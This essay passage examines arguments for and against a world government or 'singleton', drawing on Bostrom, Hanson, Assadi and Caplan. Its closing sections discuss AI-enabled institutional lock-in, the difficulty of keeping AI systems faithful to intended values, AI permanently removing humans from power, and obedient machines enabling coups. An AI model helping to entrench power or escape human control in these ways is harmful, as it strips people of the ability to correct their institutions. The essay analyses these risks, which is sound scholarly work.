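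Bertrand Russell had a similar worry about war. He told the House of Lords in 1945 that great wars had to be abolished, not just made rare, because otherwise atomic weapons would sooner or later turn London into rubble. The EA Forum's topic page *vulnerable world hypothesis* quotes the speech.

The 1 per cent is only an illustration, and it is far too high as an average for all inventions. People have made many thousands of inventions, and at 1 per cent each the chance of surviving a thousand would be about 1 in 23,000. Nearly all inventions carry no such risk, so the calculation applies only to the dangerous few, and nobody knows how many of those remain to be made.

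A good safety record is also weaker evidence than it seems, since nobody would survive a fatal invention to record it. Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire. Once they learned enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and an intense spark, one person could set the planet alight, and they would have had no warning from their long history without fires.

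Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that the urn makes invention look random. New technologies grow out of existing ones, so he proposes mapping the possible technologies, like the "tech trees" in strategy games, to find the dangerous ones before anyone develops them. Similarly, a good mechanic knows how a car's thousands of parts fit together, and so where to look for a fault that the driver couldn't locate. Bostrom partly anticipates the objection by suggesting that we imagine balls whose texture hints at their colour, with strings tying some of them together.

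Such a map would make the 37 per cent calculation less relevant, because people could avoid some of the worst draws. But an ambitious government could also use it to find a new weapon. Nielsen thinks something similar has already happened with AI, where early warnings seem to have inspired several "very power-oriented people" to found what became the leading companies. The map would therefore protect everyone only if somebody could stop people from using it to pursue dangerous technologies.

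### Four remedies

Bostrom considers four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world: restricting technology, changing people's motives, preventive policing and global governance. He does not expect much from the first two.

Ending all invention would be unrealistic, and it would itself be a catastrophe because it would mean permanent stagnation. A more modest policy is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, which Bostrom calls differential technological development. For example, scientists could avoid working on laser methods of enriching uranium and work on detecting disease outbreaks instead. Nielsen points out that markets undersupply safety because much of the benefit goes to people who do not pay for it, and he suggests taxing technologies in proportion to the harm they do. Such a tax could help within one country, but companies might move to a country without it. Changing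 the order of invention also does not help if destruction remains permanently easier than defence.

Changing people's motives does little to reduce the risk from easy nukes. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual, the people willing to devastate civilisation, might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Halving their number helps only if it brings the total below the number needed to cause the devastation, and that threshold is uncertain by several orders of magnitude. A halving covers about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, which is 10 per cent of a range of three orders and 5 per cent of a range of six.

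Ćirković is more hopeful. He argues that totalitarianism radicalises a significant share of these people, so opposing it would reduce their number, while heavy surveillance could increase that number. His leading example is a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. The example makes the mechanism easy to picture but is weak evidence of how common it is.

Better motives would help more in the "safe first strike" scenario than in the "worse global warming" one, because only a few states would have to change. Bostrom notes that the first-strike scenario would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. He suspects that, in the warming scenario, half of humanity would take a harmful action that saved each person less than 1 per cent of annual income. Even if people became twice as altruistic and held out until the saving reached 2 per cent,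 they would avert disaster only if the saving was between 1 and 2 per cent.

That leaves policing and governance. In the most extreme form of policing Bostrom imagines, everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and software alerts human officers to suspicious behaviour. He calculates that the system would cost about 140 dollars a person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output. A tyrant could use the same tags. A commenter on *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* stresses that Bostrom's claim is conditional: mass surveillance would be necessary if someone discovered a biological technology with which a single malicious user could kill billions.

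Policing within countries cannot stop states from attacking each other. Bostrom thinks effective global governance would make the solution to a safe first strike "trivial". A global authority would order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons and would inspect as intrusively as necessary. It might keep some weapons itself in case anyone rebuilt theirs. In the terms of the arms race, the inspections raise d and the authority's weapons provide F. If a state refused to police a technology that endangered everyone else, perhaps out of respect for privacy, the authority could also compel it to do so.

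An authority that could do all this to any state would be a singleton or close to one, but the hypothesis gives no reason to expect it to be a good one. Bostrom acknowledges that, for this purpose alone, a single superpower able to impose a solution on the rest of the world in an emergency would be enough. He offers the hypothesis as one reason to strengthen policing and global governance, which should count roughly in proportion to the probability that the hypothesis is true, and he does not judge the overall balance of reasons.

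Robin Hanson's blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* praises Bostrom and observes that he has for years pointed out future problems "where more governance could help". Anyone who collects such problems will find many. To weigh the case for more governance, a reader also needs to know what problems it would cause, which Bostrom says his paper hardly discusses.

### Why not wait?

Bostrom argues that governments may not have time to act if they wait until a black ball appears. States need years to explain why an agreement is necessary, negotiate it and put it into effect, and by the time the last reluctant country is ready to join, an earlier one may have changed its mind. But a vulnerability could arise within days, for instance if a blogger explained how to turn a newly published laboratory result into a weapon.

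The Cold War is his main evidence. Both sides knew the danger and could have reduced it substantially by getting rid of most of their nuclear weapons, but several decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. The world's stockpile peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986, and humanity spent well over ten trillion dollars on nuclear arms.

This is good evidence that knowing about a danger does not guarantee a quick agreement, but weaker evidence that only a singleton could have helped, because the rivals did avoid nuclear war. Scholars dispute how much luck they needed. Bostrom cites one study of near-misses that put the chance of avoiding such a war below half, and he reports that President Kennedy thought the Cuban missile crisis alone had carried a risk of between a third and a half. The political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller hold that the risk was always very low. If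 they are right, independent powers coped with their most dangerous weapon fairly well.

### Sharing the gains in advance

The 2006 paper also makes an argument about inequality. Whoever gained a decisive technological lead might use it to harm everyone else or take an enormous share of the world's resources, and might then form a singleton. Bostrom suggests that a singleton created before anyone gained such a lead could share the benefits more fairly.

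The argument depends on nobody yet knowing who will win. Suppose ten countries have an equal chance of making a discovery worth 1,000 points, and the winner would keep everything. Each can expect 100 points on average, but nine will get nothing. An agreement to share equally would guarantee each country 100 points, and a cautious government would take it. Once the race is over, the winner would have to give away 900 points to honour the same deal.

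The agreement becomes harder to reach as soon as one country pulls ahead. If a country has a 60 per cent chance of winning, it can expect 600 points and has little reason to accept 100. The countries must either settle before then or offer the leader a larger share.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which considers very rapid growth driven by AI, describes two routes to world government. One country or coalition might become much more powerful than the rest of the world combined and rule in practice, or the major powers might agree to stronger global governance, partly to prevent a race between them. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* tries to make the first route fairer in case the first project to build AGI becomes a world government. It favours an explicitly temporary project run by a coalition of democratic countries, with fixed voting shares for members and major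 benefits for countries outside the project.

These proposals are better than leaving everything to the winner, but a singleton created in advance is not automatically fair. The victors of 1945 drafted the United Nations Charter before most countries had any say, and it gave five states a permanent veto. Also, once a singleton exists, no outside power can make it keep its promises to share. To protect the poorer members' share, its founders would have to give those members enough votes or some other power over its decisions.

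### Whether treaties would be enough

If detection and penalties solve the problem, treaties that provide them should be enough. Treaties have been enough for some pollutants. Bostrom himself counts the Montreal Protocol as a success, and a commenter on *Singleton*, a post about one-world governments on the discussion site LessWrong, adds the agreements on acid rain. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, which Bostrom credits partly to treaties and other efforts against their spread.

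The scores in the arms race help explain why these treaties worked better than nuclear disarmament. A country that cheated on the Montreal Protocol stood to gain somewhat cheaper refrigerators and aerosol cans, and other countries had years to find out and respond. The treaty also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside it, a penalty that needed no world authority. A state that secretly kept a few nuclear weapons after everyone else had disarmed would gain far more, and the others might have no safe way to punish it.

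Governments need not handle treaties alone. *Farewell to Westphalia* (2025) describes Anne-Marie Slaughter's idea of "networked governance", in which states, international organisations and other bodies work on problems together. Another commenter on *Singleton* divides each country into people who care about existential risk and people who do not. Humanity might survive because those who care reliably dominate in every country, or because countries make dangerous work visible to one another and can jointly stop and punish any country where those who care lose control. The commenter thinks the second is more likely with many powers than with two. That seems right, since with only two powers, a country suspected of cheating would be judged only by its rival.

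Bostrom also recommends starting with partial measures. Governments could strengthen the ban on biological weapons and check the backgrounds of people who work in certain laboratories. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need a machine for it. He warns that these measures protect against only some black balls, and perhaps only for a time.

Treaties can therefore solve many of the problems on Bostrom's list. His second premise is plausible for a narrower group of problems, in which cheating is hard to detect and a single success is decisive. If no invention creates a problem of that kind, treaties may be enough.

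### Whether one state would do better

The third premise is that a singleton could solve the problems that rivals cannot. A commenter on *Singleton* doubted this, arguing that merging all countries would automatically end only conflicts between states, and that these would probably turn into conflicts between groups inside the new state. Existing countries already suffer revolutions, wars of secession, ethnic violence and terrorism. *Farewell to Westphalia* raises a similar objection, that global structures designed to fix the faults of national sovereignty can reproduce them at a higher level.

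Other commenters replied that wars between states have been a major problem, and that warring political parties are generally less dangerous than warring nations. The second point is true of settled democracies, but a world government would include many peoples who had never chosen to live together. The Taiping rebellion, a civil war in nineteenth-century China, killed perhaps 20 million people.

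A defender could answer that a singleton, by definition, can put down any internal threat. That keeps the premise true but makes it less useful, because anyone deciding whether to support a world government needs to know whether the real institution would ever become that strong. A body formed by agreement among 193 states might remain weaker than that for decades.

The first commenter also questioned whether a world government would be competent. Governments with full authority over their territory still mishandle predictable weather and earthquakes along known fault lines, so a world government might do no better with a pandemic. Another commenter replied that many countries manage their forests well, while overfishing has devastated the seas. This commenter argued that the only fundamental difference between the two industries is that fishing requires international cooperation. A singleton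 would make the oceans a domestic matter, and so should do better than treaties that take years to negotiate.

Another participant thought the comparison missed a more important difference. A government can give a logging company responsibility for one plot of forest and hold it to account if it cuts too much or fails to replant. Because fish move around, the authorities have to set quotas and enforce them at sea, which is difficult even for a single government. The participant asked whether fish stocks within one country's waters had done any better.

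A shared resource can collapse even after one government takes control of most of it. Canada took control of most of the Grand Banks off Newfoundland in 1977, but the cod stock still collapsed, and the government had to close the fishery in 1992. Canada no longer needed foreign consent to set a safe catch for most of the area, but it still had to estimate the number of fish correctly and disappoint people whose jobs depended on catching them. A singleton would remove the need for consent everywhere but leave the other two difficulties in place. It would therefore help most where the remedy is well understood and a few states are blocking it, as with a ban on a known weapon, and least where nobody knows what to do.

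A singleton's competence might also change over time. One speaker in *A Brief Chat on World Government* expects organisations without rivals to decay until they are only just competent enough to survive, so that two simultaneous crises would bring them down. The speaker offers no data, and Bostrom's invisible machine might not decay as a ministry does. But if the speaker is right about human institutions, a world government that handled the first dangerous invention well could still handle later ones badly.

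## The argument from long-run evolution and the settlement of space

Two of the problems on Bostrom's list, harmful directions in evolution and a wasteful race to settle space, would unfold over thousands of years or longer, and neither would require anyone to build a weapon. In both cases, people who put all their resources into expansion slowly outnumber those who keep some for other purposes.

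### Bostrom's two dystopias

Bostrom made the evolutionary argument in a 2004 paper, *The Future of Human Evolution*. He argues against the view that evolution tends towards the good, which he calls Panglossian after the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who believes that all is for the best. Bostrom says that the trend from simple self-copying molecules to animals, human minds, music and science could stop or change direction. The record is also a biased sample, because only creatures whose own evolution made them intelligent can look back on it.

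He then describes two futures in which life becomes ever more complex and capable, as the optimist expects, but loses what makes it worth having. In both, human minds run as computer programs.

In the "mindless outsourcers" scenario, these minds can buy standard modules for particular mental tasks. A mind that buys the best module for planning or calculation does better than one that does the work itself, so minds replace more and more of their own parts. Eventually the economy consists of modules trading with one another, and perhaps none of them is conscious.

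In the "all-work-and-no-fun" scenario, minds stay conscious but give up play, humour, love and art. Bostrom suggests that humans enjoy these things partly because they once helped people reproduce. Dancing or telling stories well showed possible mates and allies that a person was healthy and clever. If minds could inspect one another's abilities directly, these displays would waste effort, and the most successful way of life might be endless repetitive work.

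Bostrom calls agents who care about such activities "eudaemonic", from the Greek word for flourishing. Whatever they spend on these activities, their rivals can spend on making more copies of themselves. People today can ignore this pressure because their circumstances have changed faster than they could evolve. Many use contraception, for example, though it leaves them with fewer descendants.

### A worked example

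Suppose two lineages share a world. The Gardeners increase by 2.0 per cent per generation and spend the rest of their income on gardens, music and friends. The Growers spend everything on growth and manage 2.5 per cent. They start as 1 per cent of the population, so there are 99 Gardeners for every Grower. In each generation, the ratio of Growers to Gardeners rises by a factor of 1.025/1.02, or about 1.0049. The two groups are equal in size after n generations, where

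(1.025 / 1.02)^n = 99

This gives n = ln 99 / ln(1.025/1.02), or about 940. After another 940 generations, 99 per cent of the population are Growers.

The Gardeners do not lose a war, and at first their population grows. With enough room, it would increase more than 100 million-fold over 940 generations, but no planet could hold that many people. Once land and energy run out, one group can grow only at the other's expense. Secure property rights would let the Gardeners keep what they already owned, but most of what was still unclaimed would go to the Growers.

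An authority could stop this by taking a fifth of the Growers' growth in every generation. They would then also increase by 2.0 per cent and remain 1 per cent of the population. A tax of a tenth would leave them growing at 2.25 per cent, which would only delay their reaching half the population until about generation 1,880.

The tax rate is modest, but collecting the tax would take great power. The authority has to examine how people spend their income to identify the Growers, and a Grower can always plant a token garden to avoid detection. It also has to catch nearly every Grower. If one Grower in a thousand escapes the tax, along with all of that Grower's descendants, these untaxed Growers start as 0.001 per cent of the population and still reach half of it after about 2,350 generations. Cutting their starting number a thousandfold makes the process only two and a half times as long. The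 authority must therefore keep looking for them indefinitely and remain stronger than they are.

A single country cannot solve the problem by taxing its own Growers. It would grow at 2.0 per cent beside an untaxed neighbour growing at 2.5 per cent, and the same competition would continue between countries. This is why Bostrom thinks only a singleton could change which traits spread. In his 2006 paper, he describes this as reshaping the population's "fitness function", the relation between what agents are like and how fast they multiply. Hanson (2003) made a similar claim in a mailing-list debate, writing that nobody can take over evolution in the long run without unified control of the universe. But, as with arms races, a treaty could have the same effect if every country levied the tax and the others could reliably catch and punish any that cheated.

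### Hanson's model of the frontier

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, argued that expansion into space could intensify this pressure, even though it would give everyone more room. In his model, ships called "seeds" travel to "oases" such as stars, where colonists use the local resources to grow and then launch more seeds towards more distant oases. An oasis belongs to whoever reaches it first, because Hanson thinks it would be especially difficult to enforce property rights against ships moving at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

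Each colony has to decide how long to save resources before it launches seeds to other stars. Waiting longer lets it launch more seeds, but its descendants reach the next star later. Suppose that one lineage stays 100 years at each star and another stays 80. Both then fly ten light-years at half the speed of light, which takes 20 years. The slower lineage advances ten light-years every 120 years, and the faster one does so every 100 years. After 12,000 years the slower lineage has travelled 1,000 light-years and the faster one 1,200. The slower lineage therefore arrives at stars that are already claimed, even if it had better reasons for its choice.

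The faster lineage cannot cut its stay to nothing, because it has to build enough seeds to survive. Hanson expresses this limit with a simple relation:

G = R / (C × A)

Here G is the average number of seeds that a colony delivers alive to the next region. R is the resources the colony has gathered, minus the fixed amount that a launching site requires. C is the resources required for one seed, and A is the number of seeds the colony must launch for one to survive the flight. The leading edge advances at the highest average speed for which G is at least 1.

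At a stable leading edge, G is exactly 1. If a colony launches 1,000 seeds and one in 500 survives, G is 2. Its descendants could leave earlier, with half the resources, and still replace themselves. Any lineage that did this would pull ahead of the others, and departures would keep getting earlier until no surplus was left.

The race wastes enormous resources, because a colony on the frontier may turn what it has into a vast number of seeds and, on average, have one surviving successor, which does the same again. Hanson also calculates how many ordinary seeds a tougher one would be worth to the colonists if the risk of destruction were the same at every point of the journey. If only one ordinary seed in a trillion survived, halving that risk would raise the survival rate to one in a million, so a seed that was twice as tough would be worth a million ordinary ones. If all the colonies agreed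 to slow down, they could settle the same stars and have more left to enjoy there. No colony can slow down alone without losing its place at the front, which is why Bostrom considered the race incompatible with a singleton in 1998, when he tied the idea to global efficiency.

Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Colonists use up the resources that support rapid growth, but most starlight and much of the matter in space may remain. Those who fall behind hurry to catch up instead of building lasting civilisations. Slower colonists with different preferences might later live on what the fast ones left, a possibility Hanson mentions but does not work out in detail.

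Hanson hoped the model might also explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens. A wave of colonisation could have passed long ago and left the solar system as one of a few untouched oases. If so, astronomers should be able to see a wall of fresh colonisation, perhaps very far from Earth. Nobody has seen such a wall, so the model's support comes from its assumptions, not from observation.

Bostrom overstates the result when he writes that Hanson's model predicts this race in the absence of a singleton. The model describes a race among colonies that do not coordinate, but it does not establish that only a singleton could coordinate them. Hanson assumes that nobody enforces property rights in unsettled oases and that colonies are free to act on different values. He calls these assumptions reasonable but not the only reasonable ones, and leaves property rights and other kinds of coordination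 among colonies for later research.

### Assadi's evolutionary future

Assadi calls the general problem an "evolutionary future", one in which competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad. Competition that somebody set up on purpose, such as an election, does not make a future evolutionary, and neither does a compromise that leaves all sides slightly dissatisfied.

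Assadi's historical example is the spread of farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land, so farming communities tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Assadi doubts that most people would have chosen this change if humanity had been able to decide together.

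He describes two ways something similar could happen permanently. If technology stopped advancing, the most competitive practices at that point might remain dominant indefinitely. Alternatively, competition might change what people or machines want, so that even if somebody later gained control of the future, their choices would reflect the altered values.

An obvious objection is that people today do many uncompetitive things and survive. Assadi gives the example of nuclear power, which many countries restrict more heavily than fossil fuels even though it is generally safer. He answers that the present is unusual because people are far richer than they need to be to survive, and technology changes so quickly that the most competitive institutions don't have time to spread before the conditions that favoured them end. If growth eventually reaches a physical limit and populations keep rising,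 both protections could disappear.

Assadi thinks three conditions could prevent such a future. Two of them are a world government, which could forbid profitable but unwanted practices, and strong multilateral coordination, which could do the same without a central authority. For example, in the 1970s the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences, divided the sea into numbered places and drew lots for them. Each boat moved one place along every day, so everyone had a turn at the best spots, and the fishers enforced the rules themselves. The world's governments are much harder to organise, because they hide their military strength from one another and cannot easily bind their successors.

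Technology might help with both difficulties. States could deposit large sums that they would forfeit if they broke a treaty, or use cryptography to prove one fact about their weapons without revealing others. Rivals might even jointly build "treaty bots", machines that would enforce an agreement whatever its signatories later wanted. As a reason for caution, Assadi cites a 2015 programming contest that asked entrants to write software that appeared to inspect dismantled warheads honestly but secretly helped one side cheat. The winning program could accept an object with very little fissile material as a genuine warhead. A side that can hide such a trick in a short program might also hide one in a treaty bot.

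Coordination would also be easier if people came to want the same things. Assadi notes that an extra dollar matters less to the rich than to the poor, so a wealthier world might have less to fight about. Some political disputes are really about facts, and better research could settle those. People might also converge on moral truths, if there are any, or reach similar values through careful reflection even if there are none. These are reasonable hopes, but a minority that did not reflect could still multiply faster than those who did, and the majority would need some way to restrain it.

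The third condition is a strong and lasting advantage for defence over attack. Before ships could reach the Andaman Islands, the people there could keep hunting and gathering no matter how many farmers lived elsewhere. In the distant future, the expansion of the universe will separate groups of galaxies until none can affect another. Communities might compete hard until they reached such safety, and only then begin to live as they wished.

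Assadi turns the three conditions into a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

He gives no figures of his own. Someone who thinks each of the three safeguards has a 50 per cent chance of being missing would get 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent. Someone who is 80 per cent confident of a safeguard at every step would still get 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent. These figures are minimums because a world government might exist and fail to prevent unwanted competition. They apply only to futures in which humanity avoids extinction and does not lose control to AI, so the overall probability is lower.

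Assadi's formula assumes that an evolutionary future is certain if all three safeguards are missing. He asserts this when he sets out the formula, but writes more cautiously in his abstract that it is difficult to see how humanity could otherwise avoid such a future. Luck, weak competition or continual changes in technology might also prevent it, so the 12.5 per cent is a minimum only for readers who share his assumption.

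### Whether the trait would spread, and how fast

The worked example assumes that every child of a Grower becomes a Grower. If one in 200 became a Gardener instead, the Growers would multiply by 1.025 × 0.995 in each generation, or slightly less than 1.02, and would never overtake the Gardeners. Human values pass from parent to child much less reliably than that. So when the Growers' advantage is small, losing a few of their children to the Gardeners has the same effect as the tax.

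A larger advantage can outweigh heavy losses. In every generation, some Amish children in North America leave the community, but the population still doubles about every twenty years because families are so large.

Minds running on computers could make exact copies of themselves, values included. This would remove the protection that comes from children rejecting their parents' values. It would also help the Gardeners, who could check that every copy still valued gardens. They would have to be extremely thorough, because the descendants of a single Grower among ten billion Gardeners would make up half the population after about 4,700 generations.

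Time is another weak point in the argument. If a generation lasts 25 years, 940 generations take 23,500 years, roughly twice as long as people have been farming. Today's growers would probably not keep the same advantage through so many changes in technology and custom. But a program that copied itself once a day would go through 940 generations in less than three years. The evolutionary argument is therefore much stronger for a world of digital minds than for one of biological humans.

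Settlers in space may also go through fewer generations than Hanson supposed. *Space races* points out that his colonists make short hops, which gives evolution many chances to act. A civilisation that sent ships directly to very distant destinations would need few generations and limited resources. After 50 generations at the rates in the example, the Growers would rise only from 1 per cent to about 1.3 per cent of the population. *Space races* adds that its long-range model is not designed for speed, and that competition within the civilisation might lead settlers to behave differently.

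Gardeners may not have to grow more slowly at all. If they care about the far future, they can postpone their gardens, match the Growers' 2.5 per cent and spend the proceeds later. Assadi describes this strategy for communities that expect defence to win in the end. It works only if a safe time to stop eventually arrives, because Gardeners who postpone their gardens for ever live exactly as Growers do.

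### Whether a regional authority could hold the frontier

Even a singleton that controlled the whole solar system would struggle to govern colonies around other stars. Suppose a colony 20 light-years away breaks the rules. The authorities learn of it 20 years later, and a force travelling at half the speed of light arrives 40 years after that. If a ship left at 99 per cent of the speed of light and never stopped, a radio message sent a century later would take 9,900 years to catch it.

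So the authority would have to act before the ships left. Hanson (2008) likewise thinks that the behaviour of humanity's descendants will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. His earlier model suggests they might have plenty of time to coordinate. Under some of its conditions, colonists who want to keep up with the frontier start leaving in earnest only when growth at home begins to slow, and growth on Earth has generally accelerated over human history.

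The authority might put a machine on every ship to enforce its rules at the ship's destination, or it might forbid departures altogether. *Our Likely Future Filter*, a post on Hanson's blog, calls permanently constraining expeditions "crazy hard" and considers it unlikely. The post also describes an entrenched world government that keeps every expedition at home. That would prevent the wasteful race by giving up the settlement of other stars, and it would work only as long as nobody got away. *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* imagines a struggle between such a government and rebels trying to evade it. A single ship of Growers might be enough to start the race.

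Control over one region would not end the pressure either. When Hanson was working on his model in 1998, the computer engineer Wei Dai suggested that competing regions might concentrate their resources on their borders and leave their interiors relatively untouched. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long, though he said someone would need to model the question. If Wei Dai was right, a regional authority could protect most of what its people valued, but it would face a permanent race at its borders. This would be a much better outcome than the wildfire, and it would not require a singleton over all of space.

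### Whether uncontrolled evolution would be bad

Assadi objects to the optimists that what spreads and what is good are different properties, and that nobody has given a reason to expect them always to coincide. A world shaped by competition could still be good. He observes that the present world contains many good things and is largely the product of evolutionary processes. Farming made early farmers less healthy but eventually led to cities, medicine and far more people.

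Allan Dafoe, a researcher on AI governance, coined the term "value erosion" for the danger that competition will make the future permanently and drastically less valuable than it could have been. Under this definition, an evolutionary future could be pleasant and still count as an existential catastrophe if the best achievable future was vastly better. People who would be satisfied with a merely good future have much less reason to accept the risks of creating a singleton to prevent value erosion. Assadi adds that value erosion may be difficult to prevent, because competition strong enough to override almost everyone's choices may also defeat deliberate attempts to stop it.

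Bostrom's two dystopias are more serious, because nearly everyone would regard a universe without consciousness or joy as a disaster. Whether competition leads there depends on facts that nobody yet knows. If conscious minds are better at solving unfamiliar problems, they will keep their place in a competitive economy, and if curiosity and friendship make groups more inventive, those may survive too. But if unconscious software can do the same work with slightly less energy, it could displace conscious minds over enough generations.

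## The danger of a bad singleton

An authority able to hold back the Growers for thousands of years would have to watch everybody and win every fight, so nobody could stop it if it turned cruel or merely foolish. This is the main objection to creating a singleton. A bad state ruins the lives of its own people, but Bostrom concedes that a whole civilisation goes bad when a singleton does.

A singleton can be bad without being tyrannical. If it gently and permanently prevented people from learning anything new, it could damage the future as much as one that ran prison camps.

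### Corrections from outside

Bostrom lists five ways in which other countries limit the harm from one failing state, none of which would work against a bad singleton.

Rivals may overtake a country that stagnates. Qing China had one of the world's largest economies in the eighteenth century, but it fell so far behind industrial Britain that it lost the First Opium War in 1842. Some of its officials eventually responded by building modern shipyards and arsenals.

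Other states may also intervene. Vietnam invaded Cambodia at the end of 1978 and drove out the Khmer Rouge, whose rule had killed well over a million people in less than four years.

People can sometimes escape a bad government by leaving the country. About three million had left East Germany by the time its government built the Berlin Wall in 1961. When Hungary opened its border in 1989, the exodus resumed, and the East German regime fell apart within months. In the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government*, the law professor Ilya Somin raises as a central objection that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet".

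Technology and knowledge may come in from abroad. Japan's rulers had kept most foreigners out for two centuries when an American fleet arrived in 1853. Twenty years later the country had a railway, telegraph lines and a conscript army, all developed with foreign expertise.

Finally, a more successful society may serve as an example. Somin gives this as one reason for the fall of the Soviet bloc, whose subjects grew restless as they compared themselves with freer countries.

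None of these corrections is reliable. South Korea overtook North Korea decades ago, but the Kim family is still in power. Outside powers can also prevent a country from correcting itself, as the Soviet Union did when it sent tanks to end Czechoslovakia's reforms in 1968. But the objection depends only on the corrections working sometimes, which the cases above support.

### Totalitarian rule and the problem of succession

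In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) makes the best-known argument that a world government could become a lasting tyranny. He is concerned with regimes like those of Stalin, Hitler and Mao. According to the abstract, over 100 million civilians died under such governments, but the rulers needed only a small fraction of this brutality to stay in power and used the rest to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants. So a world government with no enemies might still have a motive for terror.

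The regimes Caplan discusses did not last long, at least in their worst form. Hitler's lasted twelve years. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao died. In extracts from the chapter that he posted on Econlib (2005), an economics website, Caplan asks whether totalitarianism is short-lived by nature or the world was lucky.

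Caplan's answer depends on succession. A founder usually believes in the cause, and the system survives if the next leaders believe in it too. But a totalitarian state with freer and richer neighbours has to keep up with them, so it must let its ablest officials learn what they are doing. The officials see that people elsewhere live better, and they lose faith. Eventually one of them takes charge and begins to reform. If the state shuts out foreign influence to prevent this, it falls dangerously behind its rivals. A totalitarian world government would have no neighbours, so it would not face this dilemma. Caplan concludes that the great political danger is movement towards world government, and the great technological danger is anything that makes succession easier.

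A reader quoted in Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6* suggests a different mechanism. A ruthless dictator gets rid of everyone who is almost as ruthless, so his successor is milder. On this account, a world tyranny would also soften after its founder died, even if it had no neighbours. The reader accepts that North Korea may be an exception, because a ruling family can train its own heirs. Both explanations fit Stalin and Mao, but two cases are too few to decide between them.

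Surveillance could help a tyranny survive both revolts and changes of leadership. The nanotechnology chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008) points out that a state able to follow every movement of its population would have more power than any repressive regime in history. Cameras alone would not have stopped Mikhail Gorbachev, who was already at the top when he began his reforms. Reliable lie detection might have stopped him, because the Politburo could have questioned every candidate about his doubts before promoting him.

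Caplan's guess is a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. In a later Econlib post (2008), he quotes his warning that exaggerated fears of other disasters could become the excuse for uniting the world, and that unification might be the greater threat. He argues that countries whose governments did nothing about poverty in the twentieth century often grew rich, while governments that waged total war on it often starved their people.

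Caplan's conclusion follows more easily from his other beliefs than from the history. In the same post he writes that, of all the catastrophes in the volume, only nuclear war gives him pause. Someone with that view gives up little by keeping countries separate, but the loss is much greater for someone who thinks a cheap and deadly invention is probably coming. Caplan also allows that unity might have some advantage in dealing with disasters. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a blog review of the volume, notes his claim that totalitarian regimes foresee disasters less well but are in some ways better equipped to handle the ones they take seriously.

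### How advanced AI could make an institution last

Caplan's tyrants depend on people, who age, die and change their minds. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence would make it feasible to build institutions that don't depend on people and that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

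The institution first has to preserve its purpose. Written constitutions do this badly because their drafters could not foresee every case and nobody can ask them what they meant. A stored digital mind could answer questions about new cases. Copies in many places would protect it against fires and earthquakes, and error-correcting codes would repair small faults in the data.

The institution then has to keep acting on that purpose. AI systems learn as they work, and what they learn might gradually change their values. The institution could guard against this by starting a fresh copy of the original mind for each important decision. It could also put the question to several systems and follow the majority. Suppose each system has a 1 per cent chance of giving a corrupted answer, independently of the others. A majority of three would then be corrupted about 0.03 per cent of the time, and a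 majority of five about once in 100,000 decisions. Voting would not help if all the systems shared a flaw, because they would all make the same mistake.

Lastly, the institution has to survive its enemies. Finnveden and his co-authors go through four things that have brought governments down in the past:

- Foreign intervention would no longer happen in a unified world.
- Ageing and death would not affect AI systems. Medicine might also abolish ageing in human rulers, although the authors cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that this would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years.
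- New technologies have often favoured new values, as farming favoured hierarchy. A power that was already dominant could absorb such changes without losing its position.
- Rebellion would be hopeless if loyal machines did the work of soldiers and police and far outnumbered everyone else.

The surveillance this requires might be fairly narrow. A dominant institution would have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival of similar strength, or leaving to settle space beyond its reach. Finnveden and his co-authors expect its rule to end only because of aliens, a lack of usable resources, or some universe-wide physical event.

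They argue that such stability is feasible, but say little about whether anyone will want it. They consider the arguments about memory and survival solid, and those about keeping AI systems faithful to their goals somewhat less certain. Nobody yet knows how to give an advanced AI exactly the values its makers intend. If nobody ever learns how, the authors expect that continued progress in AI could permanently remove humans from power, so this uncertainty is no reason to worry less about bad singletons. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a society willing to stop all progress would meet few surprises.

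Lock-in of this kind could also preserve something good, such as a rule that all major decisions must be democratic. The paper also notes that nobody would have to decide on permanence at the start. A government might first make itself secure for a few decades, then use that time to become secure for a few centuries, and there might never be a day when citizens could see that they had lost the choice.

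80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* says there is some chance that AI, surveillance, autonomous weapons and cyber warfare will soon make such stability achievable for powerful totalitarian states. It rates this as less likely than some other catastrophes 80,000 Hours has studied.

### Seizing power with AI

Machines could also remove an obstacle to taking power. A coup needs many people to cooperate, and they can refuse. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow ordered an attack on the Russian parliament building. The troops did not carry out the order, which an army of obedient machines would have followed, and the coup failed.

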